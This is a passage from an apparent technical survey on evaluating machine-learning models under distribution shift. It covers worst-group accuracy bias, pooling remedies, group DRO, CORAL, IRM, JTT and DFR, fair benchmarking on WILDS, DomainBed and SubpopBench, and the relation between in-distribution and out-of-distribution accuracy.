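Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of ten groups, and the test set has 100 examples from each. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 4 points, so some groups will score above 80% and others below. Worst-group accuracy always picks the unluckiest one. For equally good groups of equal size, its expected value is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_g \hat a_g\Big] \approx a - c_G \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}},$$

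where $\hat a_g$ is the measured accuracy and $c_G$ is how far the lowest of $G$ draws from a standard normal distribution falls below zero on average. For ten groups $c_G$ is 1.54, so the expected minimum is about $80 - 1.54 \times 4 \approx 74\%$. The model appears to have a weak group when it has none.

The bias grows with the number of groups and shrinks as they get larger:

| Number of groups, all with true accuracy 80% | Expected minimum, 100 examples each | Expected minimum, 1,000 examples each |
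|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77.7% | 79.3% |
| 10 | 73.7% | 78.0% |
| 100 | 69.5% | 76.8% |

The highest score is too high for the same reason. With ten groups of 100 examples and identical true scores, the expected gap between the best and worst groups is about 12 points. Splitting the same data into more groups exaggerates both extremes, so an auditor who examines finer groups will find a lower minimum even if the model performs equally well for everyone.

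Chance lowers a low percentile less than it lowers the lowest score. If the model were equally accurate for all 1,334 Amazon test reviewers, chance alone would bring the lowest score down to about 54%, but the 10th percentile only to about 65%.

The bias is small when one group is much worse than the others. If nine groups have a true accuracy of 90% and one has 60%, with 100 examples each, the last group will almost always score lowest, and its score will be right on average. The bias matters most when groups are small and have similar accuracy, which is also when it is hardest to tell which group is worst.

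### Four remedies

Collecting more examples from small groups reduces both the standard error and the bias. Evaluators don't have to keep the natural proportions. They can test equal numbers from each group and reweight the results to get the average. The additional examples must still represent the group, so hundreds of new clips from the same few speakers would add little.

If more data isn't available, evaluators can widen the intervals to allow for the number of groups. With ten independent groups, the chance that at least one 95% interval misses the true value is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed 5% chance of error by the number of groups, so ten groups need 99.5% intervals, which are 43% wider. At 80% accuracy with 100 examples, the margin of error grows from 7.8 to 11.2 points. The correction works even when groups overlap, but it can make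 the intervals wider than necessary.

Whether an evaluator needs to correct for testing several groups depends on the claim. An evaluator who searches ten groups and reports that one falls below 70% had ten chances of a false alarm and should correct for them. An evaluator who claims that every group is above 70% can use an ordinary 5% test for each group, as long as all ten pass, because any group that is really below 70% has at most a 5% chance of passing.

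Evaluators can also use one half of the test data to find the lowest-scoring group and the other half to measure its accuracy. In the example with ten equal groups, the second measurement would average 80%, because the chance errors that lowered the group's first score don't affect the second. The halves must be independent, so all clips from one speaker have to be in the same half. Splitting the data leaves a smaller sample for each step. The group that scores lowest in the first half may also not be the one with the lowest true accuracy, in which case the second measurement will tend to be higher than the true minimum.

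The fourth remedy, partial pooling, combines a group's own result with information from the others. In the version called empirical Bayes, the estimate for group $g$ is

$$\tilde a_g = \hat\mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_g^2}\,(\hat a_g - \hat\mu),$$

where $\hat\mu$ is an average over the groups, $\tau$ is the estimated spread of their true accuracies and $\sigma_g$ is the standard error for group $g$. Suppose the average is 80%, the spread is 5 points and a group with 25 examples scores 60%. Its standard error is about 8 points, so the fraction is $25/(25+64) = 0.28$ and the pooled estimate is 74%. If the group had 400 examples, the standard error would be about 2 points and the estimate 63%. The method moves small groups a long way toward the average and leaves large ones almost alone.

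Herlihy and colleagues developed a more flexible version for groups that combine several attributes, because such groups can be very small. In a sample of 5,000 patients from their hospital data, 2,689 were women and 620 of those women were over 80, but only six were Hispanic women over 80. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of race, age and gender had fewer than 25 patients.

Their method, structured regression, predicts each group's score from its attributes. An older Hispanic woman's group can thus borrow information from other groups of older patients, Hispanic patients and women. The model can also use other features, such as the number of recent hospital visits. It chooses its coefficients $\theta$ to minimize

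$$\sum_{g} \frac{1}{\sigma_g^2}\big(\theta_0 + \theta \cdot \phi_g - \hat a_g\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert_1,$$

where $\phi_g$ is a list of the group's features and $\lVert\theta\rVert_1$ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute sizes. The features include a separate indicator for each group, so with $\lambda = 0$ the model simply reproduces the measured scores. A very large $\lambda$ gives every group the same estimate. The researchers chose a value in between by cross-validation, which means repeatedly fitting the model to part of the data and checking it on the rest.

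To test the method, they drew 20 samples of 5,000 from about 74,000 hospital admissions and compared the estimates with the results for the full set. Structured regression, empirical Bayes and a third pooling method, the James-Stein estimator, performed about equally well, and all were much more accurate than scoring each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Structured regression has the advantage of a tested way to compute confidence intervals. These contained the true value about as often as they should and were up to 20% narrower than the usual ones.

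Pooling assumes that groups resemble one another, or at least resemble groups with shared attributes. This is reasonable on average, but auditors are often looking for exceptions. If the model fails on a small group, the pooled estimate for that group will be too favourable, because the method treats part of the failure as chance. In the speech data, pooling lowered the estimated error rates for Black men, the group with the highest rates. Herlihy and colleagues tried the method on only these two datasets, so it needs checking before use on very different ones.

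No remedy can make a small sample prove that a model performs equally well across groups. The hospital model showed no detectable differences between groups in how often it missed patients who were later readmitted, but the intervals were so wide that Herlihy and colleagues concluded only that they had too little data to tell.

### Variation between training runs

A standard error computed from the test sample applies to a single trained model. Retraining the model with different random starting parameters and a different order of examples gives a different score. Koh and colleagues trained their Camelyon17 model ten times, and its accuracy at the new hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. The binomial standard error for 85,054 patches is 0.16 points. That figure is too small because the patches come from ten slides and are not independent, but even a correct standard error would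 not include the variation from training.

Averaging over runs reduces only one of the two errors. If $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\sigma_{\text{test}}$ is the standard error from the test sample, the error of an average over $R$ runs is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \sigma_{\text{test}}^2}.$$

For Camelyon17, averaging ten runs reduces the standard error from differences between training runs to about 2 points. Retraining doesn't reduce the standard error from having few test examples, which is 6.5 points for a group with 50 examples and 70% accuracy. Every run is tested on the same 50 examples, so three runs can give similar scores that are all too high.

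A hospital that buys one trained model needs to know how much the model's measured accuracy could change with a different sample of test examples. Researchers who claim that one training method beats another also need to know how much accuracy varies between training runs. The WILDS results tables give only the standard deviation between runs, usually three, so a small value there doesn't mean that a group's accuracy was measured precisely.

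For PovertyMap, Koh and colleagues trained one model for each of five splits, each holding out different countries. The resulting standard deviation of 0.06 partly reflects differences in how hard those countries are, which affect every method alike. Two methods can therefore look indistinguishable by their averages and standard deviations even if one does better in all five splits. Comparing them split by split removes most of this shared variation.

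## Comparing training methods fairly

Researchers have proposed dozens of training methods meant to beat standard training (ERM) on new domains or on the worst-performing group. When a paper reports that one of them beat ERM, the lead may come from the method, but it may also come from more careful tuning, extra group labels or a stronger pretrained model.

### How five alternatives to ERM work

Group DRO replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group. It looks for the parameters $\theta$ that solve

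$$\min_\theta \max_g \hat R_g(\theta),$$

where $\hat R_g(\theta)$ is the average loss on the training examples from group $g$. The usual algorithm gives every group a weight $q_g$ and starts with equal weights. At each step it measures each group's loss $\ell_g$ on a small batch of examples, shifts weight toward the groups with high losses, and adjusts the model to lower the weighted loss:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta \ell_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta \ell_h}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \sum_g q_g \nabla_\theta \ell_g.$$

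Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\eta$ controls how fast the weights change. Suppose two groups have losses of 0.2 and 1.2. With $\eta = 0.01$, the value used in WILDS, the second group's weight rises from 50% to 50.25% in one step. If the losses stayed the same, it would reach 73% after 100 steps. Group DRO stops working once the network fits every training example, because all the losses are then close to zero and the weights hardly matter. Koh and colleagues therefore stopped training early.

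CORAL tries to make a network's features look alike in every domain. The features are the numbers that the network's last hidden layer computes from an input. CORAL adds a penalty for differences between the domains' feature means $\mu_d$ and covariance matrices $C_d$:

$$\hat R(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{d<e} \Big( \lVert \mu_d - \mu_e \rVert^2 + \lVert C_d - C_e \rVert^2 \Big).$$

If stain colour affects the features, slides from two hospitals will have different feature means, and penalising this difference pushes the network to ignore colour. The penalty can also push the network to discard useful information when the domains differ in content, for example when two wildlife cameras photograph different species.

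Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features $\phi$ for which the same final classifier $w$ is best in every domain. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, write the usual version as

$$\sum_d \hat R_d(\phi, w) + \lambda \sum_d \left( \frac{\partial}{\partial a} \hat R_d(\phi, a w) \Big|_{a=1} \right)^2.$$

The number $a$ scales the classifier's outputs up or down. If a slightly larger or smaller scale would lower the loss in some domain, the derivative there isn't zero and training adds a penalty. Suppose the background matches the type of bird in 95% of the images from one domain and 80% of those from another. A classifier that uses only the background has the lowest loss with log-odds of $\ln(95/5) = 2.9$ in the first domain and $\ln(80/20) = 1.4$ in the second. No single scale suits both, so relying on the background is penalized. A feature that is right 90% of the time in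 both domains needs log-odds of 2.2 in each, so one scale suits both and there is no penalty.

Just train twice (JTT) needs no group labels for the training data. It trains an ordinary model, then trains a second model with more weight on the training examples the first one got wrong. On Waterbirds, a first model that relies on the background mostly misclassifies birds on the "wrong" background, so those birds get more weight in the second round. If the first model gets 50 of 1,000 examples wrong and each then counts 20 times, these 50 make up just over half of the total weight. Examples with incorrect labels also get extra weight, which can harm the second model.

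Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer. An ERM network often computes features for both the bird and the background, but its last layer relies too much on the background. DFR freezes the other layers and fits a new last layer $h$ on held-out data, with equal weight for each group:

$$\min_h \frac{1}{G} \sum_{g} \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(h(\phi(x_i)), y_i\big) + \gamma \lVert h \rVert^2.$$

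$G$ is the number of groups, $n_g$ is the number of held-out examples in group $g$, and $\gamma$ discourages large coefficients.

| Method | Domain or group labels for the training data | Group labels for held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | Not used | Help to choose settings |
| Group DRO, CORAL, IRM | Required | Help to choose settings |
| JTT | Not used | Help to choose settings |
| DFR | Not used | Required to fit the last layer |

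### Conditions for a fair comparison

Each method should get the same tuning effort. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the accuracy of each has a standard deviation of 2 points across randomly chosen settings. The best of 20 settings will be about 3.7 points better than a typical one, and the best of five about 2.3 points better. A researcher who tries 20 settings for a new method and five for ERM would find the new method ahead by about 1.4 points, even though the two are equally good.

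The original WILDS comparison probably favoured ERM, because Koh and colleagues generally chose settings for ERM and reused them for the other methods. For CORAL and IRM, they tuned only the penalty strength, and they left group DRO's $\eta$ at its default. In the WILDS 2.0 experiments, Sagawa and colleagues tuned every method separately on every dataset. Most methods still didn't beat ERM, even though they also had unlabelled data to learn from, so unequal tuning probably doesn't fully explain ERM's strong results.

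Researchers should also state which group labels each method could use. Yang and colleagues tested three cases: group labels for both training and validation data, for validation data only, and for neither. Group labels on the training data helped group DRO a great deal but did nothing for ERM and JTT, which can't use them. Without group labels, group DRO and DFR can balance the classes instead of the groups. A table that compares group DRO using group labels to JTT without them mixes the effect of the method with that of the extra information.

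The methods being compared also need to use the same pretrained model and the same data augmentation (random changes to training images, such as crops or colour shifts). *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reported 85.7% on PACS with plain ERM, compared with 84.5% for the best published method, but it used strong augmentation and a larger pretrained network than most earlier papers.

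On Camelyon17, augmentation alone raised ERM's accuracy at the new hospital from 70.8% to 82.0%, because random colour changes imitate differences in staining. With the same augmentation, CORAL scored 77.9%, about 4 points below ERM. Comparing that score with ERM's score without augmentation would make CORAL look 7 points better.

The last condition is repeated runs. Yang and colleagues tried 16 random settings for each method, then trained with the best setting using three random seeds. This shows how much the seed matters, but not whether a method's result depended on luck in the search for settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their entire study three times, including the search, training 45,900 networks in total.

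### How to choose settings and when to stop

Yang and colleagues measured how much worst-group accuracy a model loses when researchers have no group labels and use some other score to choose when to stop training. They measured the loss against an oracle, which picks the stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy on the test set. The averages below cover six datasets. CheXpert's classes are very uneven in size, unlike those of MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photos.

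| Stop where this validation score is highest | Average loss | CheXpert | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the worst class | 1.8 points | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Mean of the class accuracies | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| F1 of the worst class | 5.1 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| AUROC | 8.4 | 10.4 | 3.2 |
| Overall accuracy | 15.0 | 30.9 | 1.9 |

On CheXpert, overall accuracy can hide failure on the rarer class. Worst-class accuracy shows this failure and needs only class labels, which every dataset has. But it can't show that a model fails on a small group within a class. On CelebA, where blond men are a small part of the blond class, choosing models by worst-class accuracy still led to a 5.0-point loss.

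In domain generalization, researchers also lack validation data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a testbed with nine methods and seven image datasets, to compare three ways of choosing settings. Researchers can hold out part of each training domain as ID validation data. They can leave out one training domain at a time, pick the settings that do best on average on the left-out domains, and retrain on all the training domains. Or they can use an oracle, meaning validation data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider the oracle a valid benchmarking method, and they let each method check that data only 20 times.

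The choice of validation data can decide whether a method appears to work. On Colored MNIST, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0% with ID validation data. With the oracle, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. A paper that used the oracle for IRM and ID validation for ERM would have reported an 18-point lead for IRM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that anyone who proposes a method also specify how to choose its settings and label oracle results as such.

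Results from DomainBed and WILDS differ on which validation data to use. In DomainBed, ERM averaged 67.0% when the researchers chose settings on ID data and 63.8% when they chose them on whole domains left out of training. In WILDS, OOD validation data was at least as good as ID data on all six datasets that Koh and colleagues checked. Using OOD data raised ERM's score from 65.8% to 70.3% on Camelyon17 and by about a point on iWildCam and FMoW, and made no difference on the other three.

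Neither result is very strong. Most of the difference in DomainBed comes from Colored MNIST, and without that dataset the averages are 69.5% and 68.7%. The Camelyon17 scores vary so much between training runs that a difference of 4.5 points could be due to chance.

Koh and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the disagreement. WILDS datasets tend to have many domains, so performance on a few unfamiliar wildlife cameras is a reasonable guide to performance on others. DomainBed datasets tend to have a few very different domains, and settings that work well on cartoons may not work well on photographs. OOD validation data is therefore most useful when it resembles the test domains about as closely as future data will.

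### Early results

Koh and colleagues published these OOD test scores in 2021. Each dataset uses its official score.

| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat | 51.2 | – | – | 47.9 |
| CivilComments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
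| FMoW | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Py150 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments by 14 points, but it scored below ERM on the other nine datasets, though some of the gaps were smaller than the variation between runs. CivilComments is the only dataset in WILDS with pure subpopulation shift, which group DRO was designed for. On Camelyon17, group DRO concentrates on the hardest training hospital, which may not resemble the test hospital.

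Even on CivilComments, much of the gain seems to come from balancing the data. The CORAL and IRM code sampled the same number of examples from each domain, and Koh and colleagues attribute both methods' gains to this sampling. In the WILDS 2.0 experiments, ERM with balanced classes reached 66.6%. This suggests that group DRO itself added only about 3 points, although its figure comes from a separate experiment.

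IRM's very low score on iWildCam may be partly due to its implementation. Koh and colleagues suspect that the usual way of estimating its penalty is biased when some domains have few examples.

DomainBed's results were similar. No method beat ERM's average over the seven datasets by more than one point, however the researchers chose the settings. With the oracle, IRM averaged 0.3 points more than ERM, but only because of Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, it averaged 1.8 points less. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't rule out that the methods can beat ERM. They also question whether anyone should expect a network trained on realistic images to recognize cartoons.

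Yang and colleagues' benchmark, SubpopBench, is more favourable to the alternatives because all its datasets involve subpopulation shift. These are the average worst-group accuracies over 12 datasets, without group labels for training or validation:

| Method | Average | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.9% | 69.1% | 57.6% | 41.7% | 66.4% |
| JTT | 60.1% | 71.2% | 48.3% | 60.4% | 65.1% |
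| Group DRO | 64.5% | 73.1% | 68.3% | 74.7% | 64.1% |
| DFR | 66.2% | 89.0% | 73.7% | 75.8% | 63.8% |

DFR's 6.3-point lead over ERM comes entirely from four datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA, CheXpert and CXRMultisite, another set of chest X-rays. On the other eight, it averaged 0.6 points below ERM. All four have imbalanced classes, and three also have a spurious correlation. The methods generally helped with these two types of subpopulation shift, but they did little for attribute imbalance and often did worse than ERM on attribute generalization.

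To find out why, Yang and colleagues balanced the data for only one part of the network at a time. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy compared with ERM:

| Part trained on balanced data | Spurious correlation | Class imbalance | Attribute imbalance | Attribute generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | +8.1 | +11.9 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Features | −0.3 | −0.2 | +1.1 | −0.4 |

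When the training data has a spurious correlation or imbalanced classes, empirical risk minimization (ERM) apparently learns good enough features, but the last layer uses them badly. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) corrects this by retraining the last layer on balanced data. When an attribute value is missing from the training data, DFR doesn't help, because there are no examples with that value to rebalance.

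### Gains from pretraining

Since these early studies, larger pretrained models have raised the scores on WILDS. To see how much of an increase comes from a new method, researchers need to compare the method with ordinary fine-tuning of the same model. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* includes this comparison for a mid-sized version of CLIP. Its method, SAE-FT, adds a penalty for activating new features during fine-tuning. A simpler baseline penalizes any change in the model's representation of an image.

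| Model | iWildCam, ID | iWildCam, OOD | FMoW, worst region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original WILDS model, ERM | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.3% |
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 8.7 | 11.0 | 18.7% |
| CLIP, ordinary fine-tuning | 47.2 | 35.6 | 40.2% |
| CLIP, simple penalty | 48.1 | 34.7 | 42.8% |
| CLIP, SAE-FT | 49.6 | 38.1 | 42.8% |

Switching to CLIP with ordinary fine-tuning added 4.6 points on iWildCam's new cameras and 7.9 points on FMoW. SAE-FT added about another 2.5 points on each, and the simple penalty did equally well on FMoW. The models being switched also differ in network design and tuning, so pretraining may not account for all of the gain from switching.

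On iWildCam, the original model and the fine-tuned CLIP have almost the same in-distribution score, but the original model loses 16.0 points on new cameras and CLIP loses 11.6. SAE-FT scores higher than the fine-tuned CLIP both in distribution and on new cameras, but its drop is almost the same, at 11.5 points.

Most of the baseline scores in that study come from an earlier paper, so the tuning effort may not have been equal. For example, a fine-tuning method called CaRot beat ordinary fine-tuning by 4.6 points on average under shifts from ImageNet, but scored only 26.8% on FMoW. Its in-distribution accuracy on FMoW was also low, at 51.9% compared with 68.6%, which may be a sign of poor settings.

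A method's gain can also depend on which pretrained model it starts from. *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025) presents a method for adapting CLIP to a new domain using a few examples from that domain. With a smaller CLIP model, the method beat the previous best by 5.1 points on iWildCam and 3.1 on FMoW. With a larger model, the gains were 2.1 and 0.3 points.

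Yang and colleagues found further evidence that pretraining data matters. They compared image models pretrained on ImageNet, a larger version of ImageNet, and a still larger collection called SWAG. Worst-group accuracy rose consistently with the size of the pretraining dataset.

### Exposure to the test domains

The web data used to pretrain a model may already include images from test domains, such as the blurred photos in ImageNet-C. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that CLIP was probably trained on most existing test domains and that researchers need harder tests.

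*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) measured the effect by training CLIP models only on natural photos, excluding renditions such as drawings. The researchers also removed wrong-domain images from the test sets. On a relative scale where 1 means no loss of accuracy, the models scored around 1 on natural photos but only about 0.4 on most sets of renditions. Results were similar for training sets of different sizes. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to generalize to drawings therefore comes from having seen drawings in training.

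These experiments used ImageNet and DomainNet, a benchmark of photos, sketches and other image styles, and didn't include WILDS. CLIP scored low on iWildCam and FMoW without fine-tuning, so it probably hadn't memorized the answers, but seeing similar images without their labels could still have helped.

In the WILDS 2.0 experiments, SwAV, a pretraining method that learns from unlabelled images, raised accuracy on Camelyon17 from 82.0% to 91.4% when Sagawa and colleagues gave it unlabelled patches from the test hospital. Using such patches is legitimate when a hospital can supply them in advance. The result then measures adaptation to a known hospital, so it shouldn't be ranked against results from models that have never seen that hospital's slides.

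### Methods that need fewer group labels

ProME, proposed by Wang and colleagues, uses no group labels for the training data. It trains a model briefly, then scores each example by how much closer its features are to the average for its own class than to that of the other class. Examples for which a shortcut gives the wrong answer should score low. ProME splits the examples at the median score and treats the two halves as domains for an IRM-style penalty. It then applies DFR to several saved versions of the network and keeps the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

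ProME needs group labels for the validation data, which it uses to fit the last layer and to choose between versions. Its worst-group accuracy averaged 87.0% on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to labels. Wang and colleagues took the other methods' scores from the original papers, so the comparison isn't controlled. On CivilComments, ProME scored 78.7%, compared with 70.0% for group DRO in WILDS, but ProME used BERT, a larger language model than the DistilBERT used in WILDS.

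The controlled experiments suggest that much of the improvement comes from DFR, which retrains the last layer. In one of them, Wang and colleagues split the data using either the model in training or a separate, fixed model. Before they retrained the last layer, splitting with the model in training gave 78.9% and splitting with the fixed model gave 69.0%. Afterwards, the figures were 90.3% and 90.6%.

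Kim and colleagues use no true group labels, either for training or for choosing settings. They start from TabPFN, which predicts the answer for a table row by comparing it with labelled rows. Their method clusters TabPFN's representations of the training rows within each class, treats the clusters as groups and applies group DRO. It adjusts only the 8,320 parameters (0.016% of the model) that control how much attention each labelled row gets.

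Their results on five datasets let us separate the effect of the training objective from that of pretraining. The table shows average worst-group accuracy. GEORGE is an older method that also clusters the data and applies group DRO, but it doesn't start from a pretrained tabular model.

| | Average loss | Group DRO on clusters |
|---|---|---|
| No pretrained tabular model | 44.7% (neural network) | 62.9% (GEORGE) |
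| TabPFN, fine-tuned | 48.0% | 72.6% |

Changing the objective added 18 points without TabPFN and 25 with it, while adding TabPFN gained 3 points under the original objective and 10 under the new one. These are rough estimates because the methods also differ in other ways. In a cleaner test, Kim and colleagues trained the same 8,320 parameters with each objective and got 47.3% with the original and 72.6% with the new one. Since each group combines a class with an attribute, some of this gain may come from better accuracy on the rarer class, as on CivilComments.

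The gains were smaller on ACS Income, a US census dataset. In tests within three states, average worst-group accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.1%. In Massachusetts, where TabPFN already scored 77.0% on the worst group, worst-group accuracy fell to 70.9%.

### Collecting different data

More labels can help far more than a new training method. In the WILDS 2.0 study, Sagawa and colleagues had true labels for some of the data they had treated as unlabelled, so they also trained ERM with those labels. This raised its score on iWildCam's test cameras from 32.2 to 44.0, although the extra photos came from other cameras. No method that used the photos without labels beat the original 32.2. On FMoW, the labels raised worst-region accuracy from 34.8% to 58.7%, while the best method without them reached 37.8%. The extra FMoW images came from the same years as the test images, so the labels removed much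 of the shift. On CivilComments and Amazon, the gains were only 2 to 3 points.

When the labeling budget is limited, a common plan is to collect the same number of examples from each group. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* questions whether exact balance is necessary. In a simplified mathematical model with four groups, balanced training data gave an adjusted accuracy of 92.1%, but a tenth of the mixes tried, including some far from balanced, reached at least 91.8%. The paper derives a formula for the change in group proportions that improves adjusted accuracy fastest.

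The researchers tested the formula on a variant of Waterbirds by repeating images from some groups. Worst-group accuracy was 37.6% with the original mix, 36.6% with balanced groups and 54.1% with the mix the formula recommended. They had picked a starting mix for which the formula predicted a large advantage over balancing, so the typical benefit is probably smaller. They also tried removing images, but those results contain an error, because the minimum over the groups for the balanced version (83.7%) is higher than the average (77.7%).

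The formula could also make DFR cheaper to use when examples from the rarest group are expensive to label. On Waterbirds and CelebA, DFR kept its worst-group accuracy when an unbalanced set of the same size replaced the balanced held-out data.

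## Checking whether ordinary test accuracy predicts accuracy under shift

A team that has no data from new hospitals or later years can still measure in-distribution (ID) accuracy. If the model with the best ID accuracy were also the best under a shift, the team could choose models by ID accuracy alone. This is close to true across hundreds of models for some shifts, but not for others. Even when the overall trend is strong, models with higher ID accuracy can do worse on many of the test examples.

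### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They tested each model on data like its training data (in-distribution, or ID) and on shifted data (out-of-distribution, or OOD), then plotted OOD accuracy against ID accuracy. After they rescaled both axes with the probit transform, the points lay close to a straight line for many shifts.

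The probit of an accuracy $a$ is $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The transform stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 98% to 99% counts about eleven times as much as a rise from 50% to 51%. Raw accuracies can't follow one sloping line indefinitely because they stop at 100%, but probits have no upper limit. The trend is then

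$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{OOD}}) \approx m\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{ID}}) + c,$$

with the same slope $m$ and offset $c$ for every model. The fit is usually given as $R^2$, the share of the variation in OOD probits that the line accounts for:

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected reproduction | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
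| FMoW | Satellite images from later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10 and FMoW, training for longer, adding training data or changing the settings moved models along the line but not off it.

Miller and colleagues explain how such a line could arise with a simple mathematical model. Suppose the inputs of two classes form round clouds of points centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$ in $d$ dimensions, with spread $\sigma$. A linear classifier whose weights $\theta$ have length 1 has accuracy $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma)$, so its probit is $\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma$. Now let the shift multiply the centres by $\alpha$ and the spread by $\gamma$, and move the centres a distance $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$. The new probit is

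$$\frac{\theta\cdot(\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta)}{\gamma\sigma} = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma} + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta.$$

In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed $\theta$, so the last term is tiny, which leaves a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. With a slope of 0.7, a model with 84.1% ID accuracy gets 75.8% after the shift, and one with 97.7% gets 91.9%. This argument works only if the shift is unrelated to what the models have learned. If they rely on backgrounds and the shift changes backgrounds, $\theta\cdot\Delta$ may not be small.

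When OOD accuracy plotted against ID accuracy forms a rising line, ID accuracy is a convenient guide for choosing models. The line also sets a baseline for new training methods, since a method that only moves a model up the line adds nothing beyond what ordinary improvements would. Many researchers also concluded that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. A model that relies more on a shortcut should gain ID accuracy and lose OOD accuracy, which would make the points slope downward. Wenzel and colleagues found no such trade-off in a large study and advised practitioners to focus mainly on reducing ID error.

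Miller and colleagues made a weaker claim because they had found exceptions. On Camelyon17, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy had anywhere from about 50% to 95% accuracy at the new hospital. Adding the simplest kind of random noise to CIFAR-10 images gave an $R^2$ of 0.44, while noise with the same statistical structure as the images gave 0.93.

Even when the line fits tightly, it is only a rough guide to which of several similar models will do best under shift. With an $R^2$ of 0.984, the scatter around the line is about an eighth of the overall spread in OOD accuracy, with both measured in probits. If OOD accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, models typically fall more than a point from the line, which is as large as many of the differences between training methods.

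### Datasets where the trend reverses

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked more closely at Camelyon17. They took ten networks that Koh and colleagues had trained with different random seeds and retrained only the last layer of each. They did this for one to ten passes through the data, using ten seeds for each combination of network and number of passes, which gave 1,000 classifiers. Within nearly all of the ten networks, in-distribution accuracy varied only slightly with the number of passes, but it moved in the opposite direction from accuracy at the new hospital.

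To get a wider range of models, they also trained 24 last layers at a time with a penalty for resembling one another:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \lambda \sum_{x}\sum_{i<j} \nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h).$$

Here $h$ is the frozen network's features for image $x$, and $\nabla_h g_i(h)$ is the direction in which classifier $i$'s output is most sensitive to them. The penalty pushes the classifiers to use different features. The pattern was much clearer with these models. In several of the networks, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then fell.

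The original WILDS results fit this pattern. When Koh and colleagues chose settings by in-distribution accuracy instead of accuracy at the validation hospital, their standard model did better at its training hospitals but worse at the new one, although that drop could be due to chance.

Earlier studies could easily have missed the reversal. When Teney and colleagues kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the points formed a vertical streak and the downward trends were no longer visible. Many studies also discard every model whose in-distribution accuracy is below the best, so they can't find the discarded models that do better under the shift.

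The team then tested five more datasets, with ordinary training methods and a record of every pass:

| Dataset | Task and shift | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WildTime-arXiv | Subject of a research abstract, other years | Clear trade-off |
| Waterbirds | Type of bird, worst group | Clear trade-off |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not, worst group | Trade-off with full fine-tuning, almost none when training only the last layer |
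| WildTime-Yearbook | Gender in a portrait, other years | Mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the best models |
| WildTime-MIMIC | Hospital readmission, other years | Mostly positive |

Waterbirds is artificial, so it adds little evidence about natural shifts. The small effect on the yearbook portraits may matter more in practice, because developers usually choose among models that are already good.

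Teney and colleagues don't estimate how common reversals are, and their six datasets would be too few to do so. Their results also don't mean that a developer must always give up ID accuracy to gain robustness, since the best published methods on Camelyon17 beat all the models in the study on both by building in knowledge about the task.

### Do the benchmarks test spurious correlations?

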